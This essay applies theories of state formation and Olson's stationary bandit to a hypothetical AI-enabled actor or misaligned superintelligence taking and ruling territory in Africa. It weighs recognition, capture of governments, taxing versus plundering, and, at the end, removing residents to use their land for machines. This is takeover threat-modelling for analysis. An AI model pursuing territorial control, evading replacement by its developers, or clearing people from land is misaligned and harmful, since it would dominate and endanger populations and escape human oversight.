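Since independence, most African governments have had even less to fear from their neighbours than Latin American landowners had from foreign armies, and many have stayed weak for decades without losing any land. In *War and the State in Africa* (1990), the American political scientist Jeffrey Herbst linked this weakness to the lack of external threat. Ten years later he added that much of the continent was too thinly populated to govern cheaply. An AI-enabled actor would face both obstacles to state-building in many of the places it could most easily seize. Machines might help it govern across long distances, but they can't make other governments accept a new border.

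### Independence without war

In Herbst's account, war helped European states raise revenue in two ways. It forced rulers to take the political risk of new taxes, which they would otherwise have put off. English state revenue made six major jumps between 1688 and 1815, each at the start of a war. War also made people more willing to pay. Herbst compares a war tax to a tax for a bridge. Both projects are useless if left half finished, so everyone has to pay, and pay much more than before. An outside enemy also gave people with different local loyalties a reason to see themselves as one nation.

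Most African countries became independent without fighting for it, and few have faced a serious threat of invasion since. Herbst, writing in 1990, found no involuntary border changes on the continent since the late 1950s. The continent's wars were rarely about land. Tanzania, for example, invaded Uganda in 1979 to overthrow Idi Amin and did not try to annex the country.

African leaders deliberately ruled out conquest. Herbst attributes this to the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which in 1963 declared any change to the colonial borders illegitimate. ISS Africa's *The AU has frozen the Somaliland debate* dates the explicit rule to a meeting in Cairo a year later. Leaders feared that one successful secession would set off many more. Nigeria and Zaire were large enough to threaten their neighbours, but they too defended the rule because they faced secessionists of their own.

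This left governments under little pressure to tax their own people directly. In the 1980s the average African state got 20.5 per cent of its revenue from tariffs, compared with 12.9 per cent for all developing countries and 1.3 per cent for industrialised ones. Tariffs were easy to collect, but the trade controls that came with them encouraged smuggling and overvalued currencies, which hurt exporters. After defence and debt payments, the average government had 15.7 per cent of national output to spend on everything else, less than the 20 per cent or so that the economist Arthur Lewis had estimated was needed.

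Herbst looked for a peaceful substitute for war but found none. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can press a government into unpopular reforms, but it cannot make a state disappear. It is also a poor common enemy for a nation, because farmers who grow export crops may gain from its terms. Herbst concluded that some African states would stay weak permanently, and that some leaders might eventually choose war to escape this.

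The second prediction has mostly failed so far. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, and the Congo war of 1998–2003 drew in the armies of several neighbours, but neither ended in a conquest that other states accepted. Eritrea did become a new state in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011, but both had the agreement of the governments they left.

### Too few people to govern cheaply

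*The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, the first chapter of Herbst's book *States and Power in Africa* (2000), starts with population density. By 1975, sub-Saharan Africa was only as densely populated as Europe had been in the year 1500.

| People per square kilometre | 1500 | 1750 | 1900 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46.4 | 78.3 | 118.2 | 294.8 |
| Europe | 13.7 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 99.9 |
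| Latin America | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Former Soviet area | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose officials at a government post can deal with everyone within $r$ kilometres, and the land has $\rho$ people per square kilometre. A ruler then needs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{\pi r^2 \rho}$$

posts for every million subjects. With a radius of 20 kilometres and the densities of 1500, that comes to 58 posts in Europe and 419 in sub-Saharan Africa. If each post costs the same, governing a person in Africa costs seven times as much.

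Other features of the continent made territory even harder to govern. Rapids and seasonal shallows blocked boats on most rivers. A single West African country could include coast, forest, savannah and near-desert, each of which needed a different way of governing. Colonial rulers did little to connect capitals with the countryside. By 1900 they had put 28 of their 44 capitals on the coast, where ships could reach them, and they governed Mauritania and what is now Botswana from towns outside those territories.

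Empty land also let people leave a ruler they disliked. Where land was plentiful, as Alonso puts it in *Theories Herbst*, it was "easier to move than to fight". In Europe, Herbst argues, rulers fought over territory once growing populations had made land scarce enough to justify spending money and men on it. In Africa, the areas with the longest traditions of centralised government, the Ethiopian highlands and the Great Lakes region, were also among the few that could feed dense populations.

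Russia shows that a determined ruler can overcome thin settlement. The former Soviet area had fewer people per square kilometre than Africa in both 1500 and 1750, yet by 1750 Russia was a great power. Siberia lowers the average, but Russian rulers had still been worried enough about peasants leaving to tie them to the land by law. Herbst himself rejects geographical determinism and treats low density as a difficulty that leaders could handle in different ways.

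Population growth has also made territory in sub-Saharan Africa easier to control. The region's population has more than tripled since 1975, and its average density is now between Europe's in 1750 and in 1900. By Herbst's reasoning, land there should now be scarce enough to fight over, and the rule against moving borders matters more than it did when there was less to gain from taking land.

### States that survive on recognition

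Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, asked how weak African states survived. The central governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had each lost control of important areas. They had at times stopped being states under Max Weber's definition, which requires a monopoly of force. But no African country had broken up or lost territory to another through violence.

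Their answer was that statehood has two parts. Empirical statehood means controlling a territory and its people. Juridical statehood means having the legal standing of a state among other states. Biafra and Katanga, which broke away from Nigeria and the Congo in the 1960s, each controlled a large territory for a time, but neither became a lasting state. Uganda kept its legal standing throughout its worst disorder. In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, Jackson later called such countries quasi-states, "independent largely by international courtesy".

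The same article reports more than 41 successful coups in 22 African countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981, or about one every seven months. Over the same period, nobody created a new state by force. Those who seized the capital usually inherited the country's legal standing, unlike those who seized only a province. For an AI-enabled actor that wants the benefits of a state, this is probably the most important finding in the literature on Africa.

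### Replies to Herbst

Herbst's argument is mostly about countries since independence, but African rulers fought many wars before colonisation. He cites the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, where constant war produced institutions for mobilising people and supplies. War could evidently build states in Africa too, at least where a ruler could keep people from leaving.

*The Legacy of Historical Conflict* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2014) found that African areas with more recorded conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict after independence, along with less trust, stronger ethnic identity and weaker national identity. Herbst expected war to create national feeling, not weaken it. *Is Africa Different?* (Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, 2019) mapped more than 1,500 early conflicts in Africa, Asia and Europe. In Africa as elsewhere, places with more early conflict later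 had governments that could raise more tax. These places also had less civil war in most other regions, but more in sub-Saharan Africa. Colonial rule came between the old wars and the modern outcomes, so neither study can show what those wars would have produced if African states had kept competing.

Africa has had many civil wars, but Herbst thought they could not build states the way interstate wars can, because they set parts of the population and even parts of the government against each other. Taxpayers will not unite behind a government that many of them are fighting. This argument is convincing for governments but less so for rebels, because a recognised state may be certain to survive its civil war, while a rebel movement that runs out of money or recruits can be wiped out.

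Critics can also read the argument as a recommendation of war, as Herbst anticipated. He wrote that it is "important not to glorify war", that nobody would advocate it as a solution for Africa, and that wars there might do more harm than Europe's did without building comparable states. He proposed extra aid for countries that take in migrants from states with no prospects, and for neighbours willing to integrate. He still thought states were unlikely to become strong peacefully.

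Even a leader who cared only about state strength would have little reason to take Europe as a model. *Making or un-making states* (Jüde, 2022) cites a count of about 500 political units in Europe in 1500 and 25 in 1900. War did not cause all of this fall, but on this evidence a weak country that chose war to grow stronger would be more likely to be absorbed by another state than to become a major power, as Prussia did.

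### Three movements that won

Jüde tested the theory on rebels instead of governments. He compared three African movements that won their wars and took power around 1990 but differed in how they got the means to fight.

| Movement | Main source of money and supplies | Organisation built during the war | After victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAPO, Namibia | Foreign governments and UN agencies | An exile leadership and an army, with no territory | Governed a recognised state |
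| SNM, Somaliland | Ethiopia, then clan elders | Regiments based on sub-clans | Split within a few years |
| EPLF, Eritrea | Its own taxes, businesses and fundraising | A government with 11 departments | Ran a strong and repressive state |

SWAPO, the South West Africa People's Organization, fought South African rule in Namibia for 23 years. The Soviet Union, Cuba and other friendly governments supplied about 60 per cent of its funds. Much of this support came because the OAU and the UN had recognised SWAPO as the representative of the Namibian people. With this outside support, SWAPO barely needed its own members. When fighters protested against corruption in 1976, its leaders had the Zambian army arrest between 1,600 and 2,000 of them, about half of SWAPO's force.

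After the Somali National Movement (SNM) lost Ethiopia's support in 1988, clan elders raised money, distributed food, settled disputes and recruited fighters for it. Jüde calls this indirect extraction, because intermediaries collect the resources. The SNM could call up several thousand men at short notice but could not feed them for more than a few days. It won in 1991, formed Somaliland's first government and soon split into warring factions. Somaliland began to tax and to demobilise fighters only under the next government, which took office in 1993.

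The Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) lost its Arab funding in 1975, and the Soviet Union backed Ethiopia against it, so it had to find its own resources. It set up committees that pushed aside village authorities, charged customs on the Sudanese border, farmed nationalised land, captured Ethiopian weapons and opened branches among Eritreans abroad. By the end of the war it had 95,000 fighters from a population of at most about 3 million, and it ran schools and a well-regarded system of clinics. About 12,000 of its members became the first civil service of independent Eritrea.

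Jüde concludes that war makes states only when an armed movement has to extract resources itself. The comparison fits this conclusion well, but he calls it a plausibility test, not proof. Causation could also run the other way, since a disciplined movement can tax more easily. Much of the EPLF's money came from Eritreans in Europe and North America, who at first gave it voluntarily. Jüde counts this as direct extraction because the EPLF's own staff collected it. His argument therefore depends more on who had to build the organisation to collect the money than on where the money came from.

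A ruler who rented a complete AI tax system from a software company would be closer to the SNM than to the EPLF. The ruler would receive the revenue, but the supplier would know who owed what and how to collect it, as the elders once did. If the supplier withdrew, the ruler would have very little ability to collect taxes.

Somaliland also complicates the idea that direct extraction is the better path. The SNM depended on the clans, which left it with a weak government, but Jüde thinks its roots in local society helped with demobilisation and long-term peace. Somaliland went on to hold competitive elections, while Eritrea, which had the more capable organisation, became a dictatorship.

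### How much distance machines can remove

Extending the reach of each government post would do more than any other change in technology to make empty land governable. In the formula for government posts, the number needed falls with the square of the radius each post covers. If drones and sensors let each post cover a radius of 40 kilometres instead of 20, a ruler of land as thinly settled as Africa in 1500 would need 105 posts per million people instead of 419.

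Drones mainly extend the distance at which officials can see people, but the radius in the formula is the distance at which officials can deal with them. Suppose a drone spots a cattle raid 80 kilometres away. Police driving there at 20 kilometres an hour on a bad track will arrive four hours later. Cameras and sensors are more useful for fixed things such as pipelines, power lines and border crossings, where a ruler knows in advance what to watch and can keep a repair crew nearby.

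Automation could help more with the staffing of each post. Herbst noted that even basic state agents such as tax collectors, census takers and agricultural advisers had disappeared from many rural areas. One official with a good AI system could do part of each job, and farmers with a phone signal could ask about a crop disease without meeting anyone. If that halved the cost of each post, it would reduce the cost per resident as much as doubling the population density would.

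Public services show the limits more clearly:

- **Roads.** A 100-kilometre road that serves people within 5 kilometres on either side reaches 13,600 people at sub-Saharan Africa's density of 1975 and 99,900 at Europe's. Software does not change that ratio. Drones can carry medicines over a gap in the road, but not a harvest.
- **Clinics.** In Rwanda, drones have delivered blood to hospitals since 2016. AI can also help a nurse with a diagnosis. Somebody still has to give the transfusion or deliver the baby.
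- **Courts.** A judge can hear a case by video, but in a dispute over land someone usually has to walk the boundary with the neighbours.

A ruler could skip all of this and only watch and tax people, but that tends to fail. Herbst quotes the political scientist Goran Hyden, who explains that African peasants who depended on rain and their own labour got little from the state, which limited how far it could enforce its policies. That limit would matter much less to an actor that wanted the land only for its electricity.

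### What Somaliland goes without

Somaliland is the best modern example of a territory that functions largely as a state but has little legal standing as one. Britain gave it independence on 26 June 1960, and days later it joined the former Italian colony to the south to form Somalia. It declared independence again in 1991 and has its own government, currency and security forces. Its supporters argue that its claim is consistent with the African rule on borders, because Somaliland claims only the borders it had as a British colony.

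For 34 years no UN member recognised Somaliland, and the costs are clearest in finance. Daily Maverick reported some years ago that lenders charged an extra 7 to 8 percentage points because Somaliland was unrecognised, and that its central bank could not register a code with SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. In an older report, IPS put the whole government budget at about $250 million, with some 60 per cent going to police and security forces, and noted that Somaliland had no access to large-scale World Bank or IMF support. Seamen at the port of Berbera earned about $220 a month, less than foreigners, because they did not belong to an internationally recognised organisation.

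Recognised Somalia has had far less control over its own territory, where the jihadist group al-Shabaab still mounts attacks. But according to Horseed Media's *De-risking Somalia is a false economy*, it received debt relief in 2023, and the UN lifted its arms embargo on the government the same year. Somalia also won a seat on the UN Security Council and held the council's presidency in January 2026. RTÉ reported that Somalia said it would use the month to resist Somaliland's recognition. Still, recognition does not guarantee access to international banking. Horseed Media's main complaint is that foreign banks avoid Somali banks even when the Somali banks follow the rules.

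People in Somaliland have found ways round some of this. Horn Tribune's *Somaliland's Banking Act* (2026) says that people usually pay by mobile money and that the economy depends heavily on remittances. The Brenthurst Foundation's *Somaliland* (2019) reports plans for a trade corridor with Ethiopia, despite the obstacles to foreign investment. An AI-enabled ruler could probably manage domestic payments just as well, but buying advanced chips would be much harder. Exporters may need a government licence, and the buyer's address would legally be in another country, which could object.

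Iraq has shown how effective such an objection can be. In 2023 it won an arbitration case against Turkey for carrying oil from Iraq's autonomous Kurdistan region without Baghdad's consent. Turkey shut the pipeline, and it stayed shut for two and a half years. The Kurdish government had oil, an army and a willing customer, but the legal right to sell the oil belonged to Baghdad.

### One recognition and its limits

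Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025. Its likely motive, according to The National's *Somalia warns Israel's Somaliland recognition threatens Horn of Africa stability* (2025), was the territory's position facing Yemen, whose Houthi forces had been firing at Israel. The African Union (AU), which replaced the OAU, rejected the move the same day and later demanded that Israel revoke it. The United States defended Israel's decision at the Security Council, but President Trump said he would not follow it. The Irish Times (2025) quotes him asking, "Does anyone know what Somaliland is, really?"

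Somaliland's relations with Israel grew closer during 2026. In late October an Israeli ambassador presented credentials in Hargeisa, the capital, according to *Israel Presents Credentials to Somaliland and Begins Building Its New Embassy* (Somaliland Sun, 2026). That month Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia. Nine days later China and Djibouti jointly rejected recognition of Somaliland, according to *Trump's Somaliland Remarks Meet China–Djibouti Pushback* (Saxafi Media, 2026). By late 2026 Israel was still the only UN member known to have recognised Somaliland.

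Even Israel's recognition of Somaliland may not be secure. Ncube (2026), in *Israel Vote Clouds Somaliland Recognition*, cites Israeli media reports that Somaliland feared losing it after Israel's election on 27 October, though unnamed Israeli figures said the recognition would not change. Somaliland's control of the territory it claims is also incomplete. Hoehne (2026), in *Why the US should not recognize Somaliland*, photographed damage from the 2023 fighting between Somaliland's forces and local clan militias at Lasanod, in the east, where many people prefer ties with Somalia.

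One friendly government can open an embassy, but joining the IMF requires a vote of its members. Kosovo joined the IMF and the World Bank in 2009, when about 60 countries recognised it. A territory can also prosper with little recognition. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan, yet it trades with nearly everyone, partly because they need its chips. An AI company with products that other countries could not do without might hope for the same treatment. But Taiwan built its economy with decades of American protection, on land that its government already held.

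### How strong the norm against conquest is

African governments still defend the rule on borders almost unanimously, as their response to Israel's recognition of Somaliland showed. ISS Africa notes that the African Union has no practical means of enforcing it. The rule survives because most governments believe their own borders are at stake, and they would have at least as strong a motive to resist a company or an AI system as they have to resist Somaliland.

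Elsewhere the record is more mixed. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian provinces in 2022. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become very rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. The attackers tended to seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war. They often chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

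This suggests that the norm is strong against conquering a whole state but weaker against taking a small part of one. An AI-enabled actor that seized a thinly settled district might therefore avoid a large war, especially if it had a powerful ally. It would be much less likely to get the district accepted as its own. Repeated seizures would also make a large war more likely, because they would no longer look like a minor border problem.

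### Governing through a recognised government

A firm could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the existing government in place and controlling what it does. In 1926, for example, the American tyre company Firestone leased up to a million acres in Liberia for 99 years, at six cents an acre. The deal included a $5 million loan and foreign advisers to supervise Liberia's finances. Liberia remained legally independent. When its revenue collapsed in the 1930s, it suspended repayments, and the US government refused Firestone's request for a warship.

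A private army can do the same for a government's security. In 1995 Sierra Leone hired the South African company Executive Outcomes, which drove rebels back from the capital and the diamond fields within months. The company left in early 1997, and soldiers overthrew the government that May.

Local businesses can also gain this kind of power. *Somaliland's authoritarian turn* argues that cross-border corporate networks acquired so much political authority in Somaliland that they created an "oligopolistic state" rather than a democratic national government. The networks' owners had family and clan ties to the people in office, an advantage that a foreign AI company would lack.

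An AI system would gain even more from such an arrangement than a firm, because it has no legal standing of its own. If a president signed whatever the system drafted, the loans, treaties and chip orders would be as valid as any others. In September 2025 Albania went some way towards giving software an official title by naming a system called Diella minister for public procurement. However, people built Diella, the prime minister remained responsible for it, and nothing suggests that it has aims of its own.

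This kind of control depends on the person who signs for the state. A president who owed everything to a company or an AI system could still break with it, as Liberia broke with its creditors, and keep the country's recognition. A coup could have the same result, and the governments easiest for a newcomer to capture are also the easiest for rivals to overthrow. If Jüde is right, a government that lived on the newcomer's money would also have no more reason than SWAPO did to build an administration, so the newcomer might control the country's UN seat but very little of its countryside.

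## Whether an AI ruler would tax or plunder

An AI-enabled actor that gained control of a populated district would have to decide how much to take from it. It could seize everything of value at once, or take a share every year and leave people enough to keep working. Bellicist theory mostly assumes the second choice, since a ruler who takes everything has little to tax the following year. The ruler's choice depends on how long he expects to stay and whether his subjects' work is worth having.

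### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) writes that he got the idea of the stationary bandit from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, but he was known for suppressing bandits and for defeating the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, even though White Wolf would have robbed them once and left. Olson argues that people produce very little when they expect bandits to take whatever they have. A bandit who drives off the others and takes only a regular share gives people a reason to plant and save, and ends up with more for himself.

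Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a third of all income also gets a third of any increase, so he gains by keeping order and building roads. He stops spending when another dollar would raise national income by only three dollars, because his share of that is one dollar. A road that cost $100 and raised output by $250 would be worth building for the country, but this ruler would not build it because his share would be only $83.

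McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, developed the argument formally. In their model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate, the ruler chooses a tax rate $\tau$ and an amount $G$ to spend on public goods so as to maximise

$$\tau\,Y(G,\tau) - G$$

Total output $Y$ rises with public goods and falls as taxes discourage work. The ruler does best when

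$$\tau\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial G} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Y + \tau\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial \tau} = 0$$

The first condition is the rule about the last dollar of spending. Under the second, the ruler raises the tax rate until any further increase would lose as much revenue through reduced output as it gained. His subjects are better off than under roving bandits, but they pay the rate that brings him the most revenue.

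Residents could not easily improve matters through a local government. Azfar and McGuire show that if a ruler like this let a province elect a council with the power to tax and spend, the council would not use that power. The ruler's taxes would already be so high that any further tax would cost residents more than the services it funded were worth to them.

A ruler who earns money in the local economy as well as taxing it would tax less. In Olson's example, the ruler's best tax rate is one-third, and the last dollar of tax collected reduces the country's income by three dollars. A ruler who lives only on taxes loses a third of that, or one dollar, so he breaks even. One who also earns a third of the country's market income loses another dollar and would prefer a lower rate. An AI company that sold its services to the people it governed would therefore have reason to tax them more lightly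 than an AI system that wanted only their output.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Each ruled for more than 25 years and presided over a famine that killed millions, so a short time horizon can't explain what they did. An AI ruler might be more calculating than they were, but its subjects' prosperity might not serve its aims.

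### Four settings for a superintelligence

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that gives no weight to their welfare. In the running example, the AI wants to make paperclips and can either buy or steal the zinc it needs from people. Thompson then changes the example step by step to weaken the people's position.

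| Setting | What restrains the AI | When the restraint works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Fines, limits on electricity or computing, loss of internet access | Punishing the AI costs people less than the theft does | It buys the zinc |
| Several rival AIs | People can move to a rival's territory | The AI is patient enough | It takes a limited share |
| One dominant AI | People produce less after it robs them | The AI is patient enough | It taxes them |
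| An AI with no long-term stake | People produce only what they need until it pays | The AI will wait for delivery | It pays in advance |

The second and third settings share one condition. If the AI takes everything, it gets $S$ in the first year and $s$ in each later year, when people have lost the will or means to produce much. If it takes only a tolerable share, it gets $T$ every year. Thompson assumes that $S > T > s$. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts today on one unit it will receive next year.

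Taxing for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$ to the AI, and plundering is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. Taxing is at least as good when

$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

The left-hand side is the present value of the drop from $S$ to $s$ that plunder would cause next year. The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything.

In the second setting, people also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival steals less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If all the AIs were equally greedy, or agreed not to compete, moving would not help.

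In the fourth setting, the AI pays in advance when $\beta \ge I/E$, where $E$ is what it gets from trading, $I$ is what it gets from ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ is its discount factor between payment and delivery. With $E$ at 50 and $I$ at 30, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.6. People can withhold their future work because the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined.

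The fourth setting is the least convincing. Thompson assumes that robbing people who produce only for themselves brings the AI less than trade does, but in the second and third settings he assumes that even a ruined population yields more through theft than through trade. If theft does yield more, an AI with no better use for its time would steal. The fourth setting also leaves out forced labour, which is how the Spanish got workers for the silver mines at Potosí. Thompson considers enslavement separately and argues that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate slaves because healthy ones produce more. That argument requires the owner to have a long-term stake, which the fourth setting removes.

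Thompson also writes that people become worse off with each successive setting. But under the paper's payoffs, they do better in the fourth setting than in the third if the AI pays in advance, because they sell their output instead of losing part of it to tax.

### How long the ruler expects to last

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 40 and $s$ is 10, the AI taxes when $\delta$ is at least $60/90$, or about 0.67. A ruler who values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's has a $\delta$ of 0.95, which is well above that threshold, so it would tax.

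A ruler's time horizon depends on how long it keeps control of the territory. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people can back it up, but even an immortal system could lose control of its territory within months. If the chance of losing control in any year is $q$, the ruler should multiply its discount factor $\delta$ by $1-q$. The table starts from a discount factor of 0.95.

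| Yearly chance of losing control | Effective discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of plundering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 800 | 290 | Tax |
| 10% | 0.86 | 276 | 159 | Tax |
| 20% | 0.76 | 167 | 132 | Tax |
| 30% | 0.67 | 119 | 120 | About equal |
| 40% | 0.57 | 93 | 113 | Plunder |

A 30 or 40 per cent chance of losing power each year is realistic for a newcomer. The Islamic State faced a coalition within months of taking Mosul, and rivals could catch up within a year or two with an actor whose lead came from software. The table leaves out the risk that plunder makes the ruler less secure. If plunder provoked a revolt, taxing would look better, at least to a ruler who thought that restraint could keep it in power.

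Olson argues that an insecure ruler will seize any asset whose tax yield over his expected time in power is less than its total value. He suggests that this gave subjects good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and that it could make hereditary succession useful even when the heir was incompetent. An AI system that could hand power to a copy with the same aims would have no succession problem, but one that expected its developers to replace it with a newer model would be planning for a very short reign.

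Rulers can also promise restraint. Thompson suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the promise would produce more. Olson's objection to such promises by kings also applies to an AI ruler, because no one has the power to enforce the promise against it. People might be able to inspect an AI's software, which no one could do with a king's mind, but an AI that can rewrite its own software can also remove the commitment.

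### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

The best evidence on time horizons comes from eastern Congo, where Henn and colleagues studied what happened after an army operation stopped the FDLR, a Rwandan-led rebel group, from taxing villages. The FDLR had controlled most of the Basile chiefdom since 2005 and behaved much as Olson would predict. It collected a poll tax in 94 per cent of its villages and road tolls in 83 per cent, took about $65 a year from each household, and ran courts. Armed attacks were half as common in those villages as elsewhere.

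In March 2009 the Congolese army and the UN began Operation Kimia II with about 30,000 troops against at most 4,000 rebels. The rebels left their villages in Basile without a fight and settled in the hills and forest nearby. The army then failed to guard many of the villages it had taken. The Congolese government launched the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so a local rise in violence probably did not cause it.

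Henn and colleagues used the same yearly histories of 239 villages as Sánchez de la Sierra's study of mineral prices. They compared changes in the villages the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with changes in other villages, leaving out one district where a separate army reorganisation had disturbed security. They found that violence rose sharply in the villages the rebels had lost.

| What happened in a village during a year | Before the operation | Estimated effect |
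|---|---|---|
| An FDLR attack | 7% | +24 percentage points |
| Kidnapping | 6% | +23 |
| Plunder | 7% | +20 |
| Rape | 4% | +12 |
| Killing | 6% | No clear effect |

The evidence favours theft as the rebels' motive over revenge or an attempt to win the villages back. Attacks for plunder rose by 22 points and punitive attacks by 4, while attempts at reconquest did not rise. The rebels used informants to find the richer households and often kidnapped men to carry the goods. In interviews, 22 former perpetrators described 51 attacks, of which 42 were for plunder.

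Attacks rose only in villages where the rebels now rarely collected anything, which suggests that lost income was not the only cause. The rebels were poorer and needed money, but Henn and colleagues reasoned that poverty alone would have led them to rob every village within reach.

Plunder brought in much less than taxation. After the operation, theft cost the average household about $4 a year. Households' informal taxes fell from $66.80 to $39.63, and most of the remaining amount went to state officers. People were therefore better off financially without the rebels, but for four to five years they lived with far more kidnapping and rape. The attacks stopped once the army had secured the area and the rebels had moved to other provinces.

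The study is persuasive about why these rebels attacked, though it covers only 18 villages in Basile and relies partly on memory. It tests Thompson's condition less directly, because the FDLR had already lost its villages and could only plunder them or take nothing. A ruler who still holds a village but expects to lose it might plunder it first or keep taxing it. The data show no rise in attacks before the operation, but the rebels may not have known it was coming.

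The study does give a rough idea of how much patience taxing requires. An average raid took goods worth $5,465, while a village paid about $1,490 a month in tax, so taxing overtook a single raid after 3.7 months. If plunder left nothing to take later, Thompson's condition would reduce to

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{S}{T}$$

where the left-hand side is the ruler's expected stay, if it discounts the future only because it might lose control. For the FDLR, $S/T$ was less than four months because villagers owned so little. In a rich country, private wealth is roughly five years' national income and taxes might take 40 per cent of income, so seizing everything would equal more than twelve years of tax. Much of that wealth, such as houses and company shares, would lose value as soon as the ruler seized it. Even so, a wealthy city is a greater temptation to an insecure ruler than a poor village.

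If an opposing force drives an AI-enabled actor out of villages it taxes but cannot guard them afterwards, the actor could begin to target the people it used to tax. A force too weak to hold the villages may do better to negotiate.

### What a negotiated deal costs

Henn and colleagues compared Kimia II with the Sun City agreement, which brought many Congolese rebels into the national army in the early 2000s. In villages held by groups that joined the deal, rebel control fell from 90 per cent to less than 10 within three years, and the state's share rose from under 10 per cent to 40. The proportion of these villages that were attacked fell from 30 per cent to less than 10.

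After the agreement, however, new armed groups multiplied, and some openly demanded army posts or government jobs. Mutinies became more frequent. Laurent Nkunda, who had ties to one of the former rebel movements, built up a force of about 10,000 with its own chain of command. Henn and colleagues are more cautious about these effects, since much else was changing in Congo and there is no comparison group for the country as a whole. Still, it makes sense that rewarding one group for ending its fight encourages others to start fighting. A government that gave an AI-enabled group a province or a contract in return for peace might face the same problem sooner, because imitators can copy software faster than they can raise a militia.

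### Whether people's work stays worth taxing

A patient ruler taxes people only if they produce something it wants. Thompson defends the assumption that they would by citing the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from dividing work even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time to produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or an engineering design worth 1,000 kilograms of zinc. A person can produce one kilogram an hour and no designs. The AI is a hundred times better at mining, but for each hour it spends mining, it gives up a design worth ten times as much as the zinc, so it should leave the mining to people and tax them.

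The argument works while computing time is scarce. If the AI can easily build another machine, it can have both the design and the zinc. A ruler can also use comparative advantage to decide what to do with the people it has, but not to decide whether it gains from having them. People need food, land and energy, which might produce more if used for something else. thezvi's *Dos Capital* quotes Paul Crowley's version of this objection: if AI does everything a person can do for less than it costs to feed them, why would anyone employ them?

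Wage models suggest how AI might change the tax base. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models employers as paying the lower of the worker's wage and the cost of AI for replaceable work. Once AI is cheaper, its price sets the value of that work. If software does an hour of bookkeeping for ten cents, a ruler can't collect much tax from bookkeepers. Workers whose skills complement AI can still earn more.

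*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) extends the argument to the case where machines can do all mental and physical work. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce factor and most people earned little more than they needed to survive. Industry made labour scarce, and average earnings rose to about 20 times subsistence. If machines could do all work, labour would no longer be scarce, and its value would fall as machines accumulated. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds, however, that automation first raises wages and later lowers them, for a given stock of capital and workers.

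For now, Thompson's assumption is sound. People still do most of the physical work in any district, and even Ukraine's robots need people to load and repair them. An AI ruler in 2026 that drove away its farmers, miners and electricians would soon have no power. But a patient ruler also considers later decades, and Thompson's $T$ is constant. If $T$ and $s$ both shrank by 30 per cent a year, this would affect the ruler's choice in the same way as a 30 per cent yearly chance of losing control. In the worked example, even a perfectly secure ruler would then be close to choosing plunder.

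### Using the land without the people

Thompson's AI can trade with people, tax them, steal from them or ignore them. The extension below, which is not in the paper, lets it also remove people and use their land for machines. Olson mentions an early version of this problem, in which hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep captives because a captive produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. Scottish landlords in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries made a similar calculation when they evicted tenant farmers because sheep were more profitable.

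Let $M$ be what machines on the land would earn each year after running costs, and $F$ the one-off cost of clearing the land and building on it. Clearing could mean buying people out, expelling them or killing them. Replacing the residents beats taxing them when

$$M - (1-\delta)\,F > T$$

The term $(1-\delta)F$ spreads the one-off cost over the years the ruler expects to benefit. The next table uses the earlier values of $S$, $T$ and $s$, with $M = 60$ and $F = 300$.

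| Effective discount factor | Value of plundering | Value of taxing | Value of replacing people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 113 | 93 | −160 | Plunder |
| 0.76 | 132 | 167 | −50 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 | Replace |

With these invented numbers, the ruler taxes only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.93. Below that range it plunders, because it expects to lose the territory too soon for taxing to be worthwhile, and above it the ruler has time to recover the cost of clearing. Patience protects people from plunder in Thompson's model, but here it also makes clearing more attractive.

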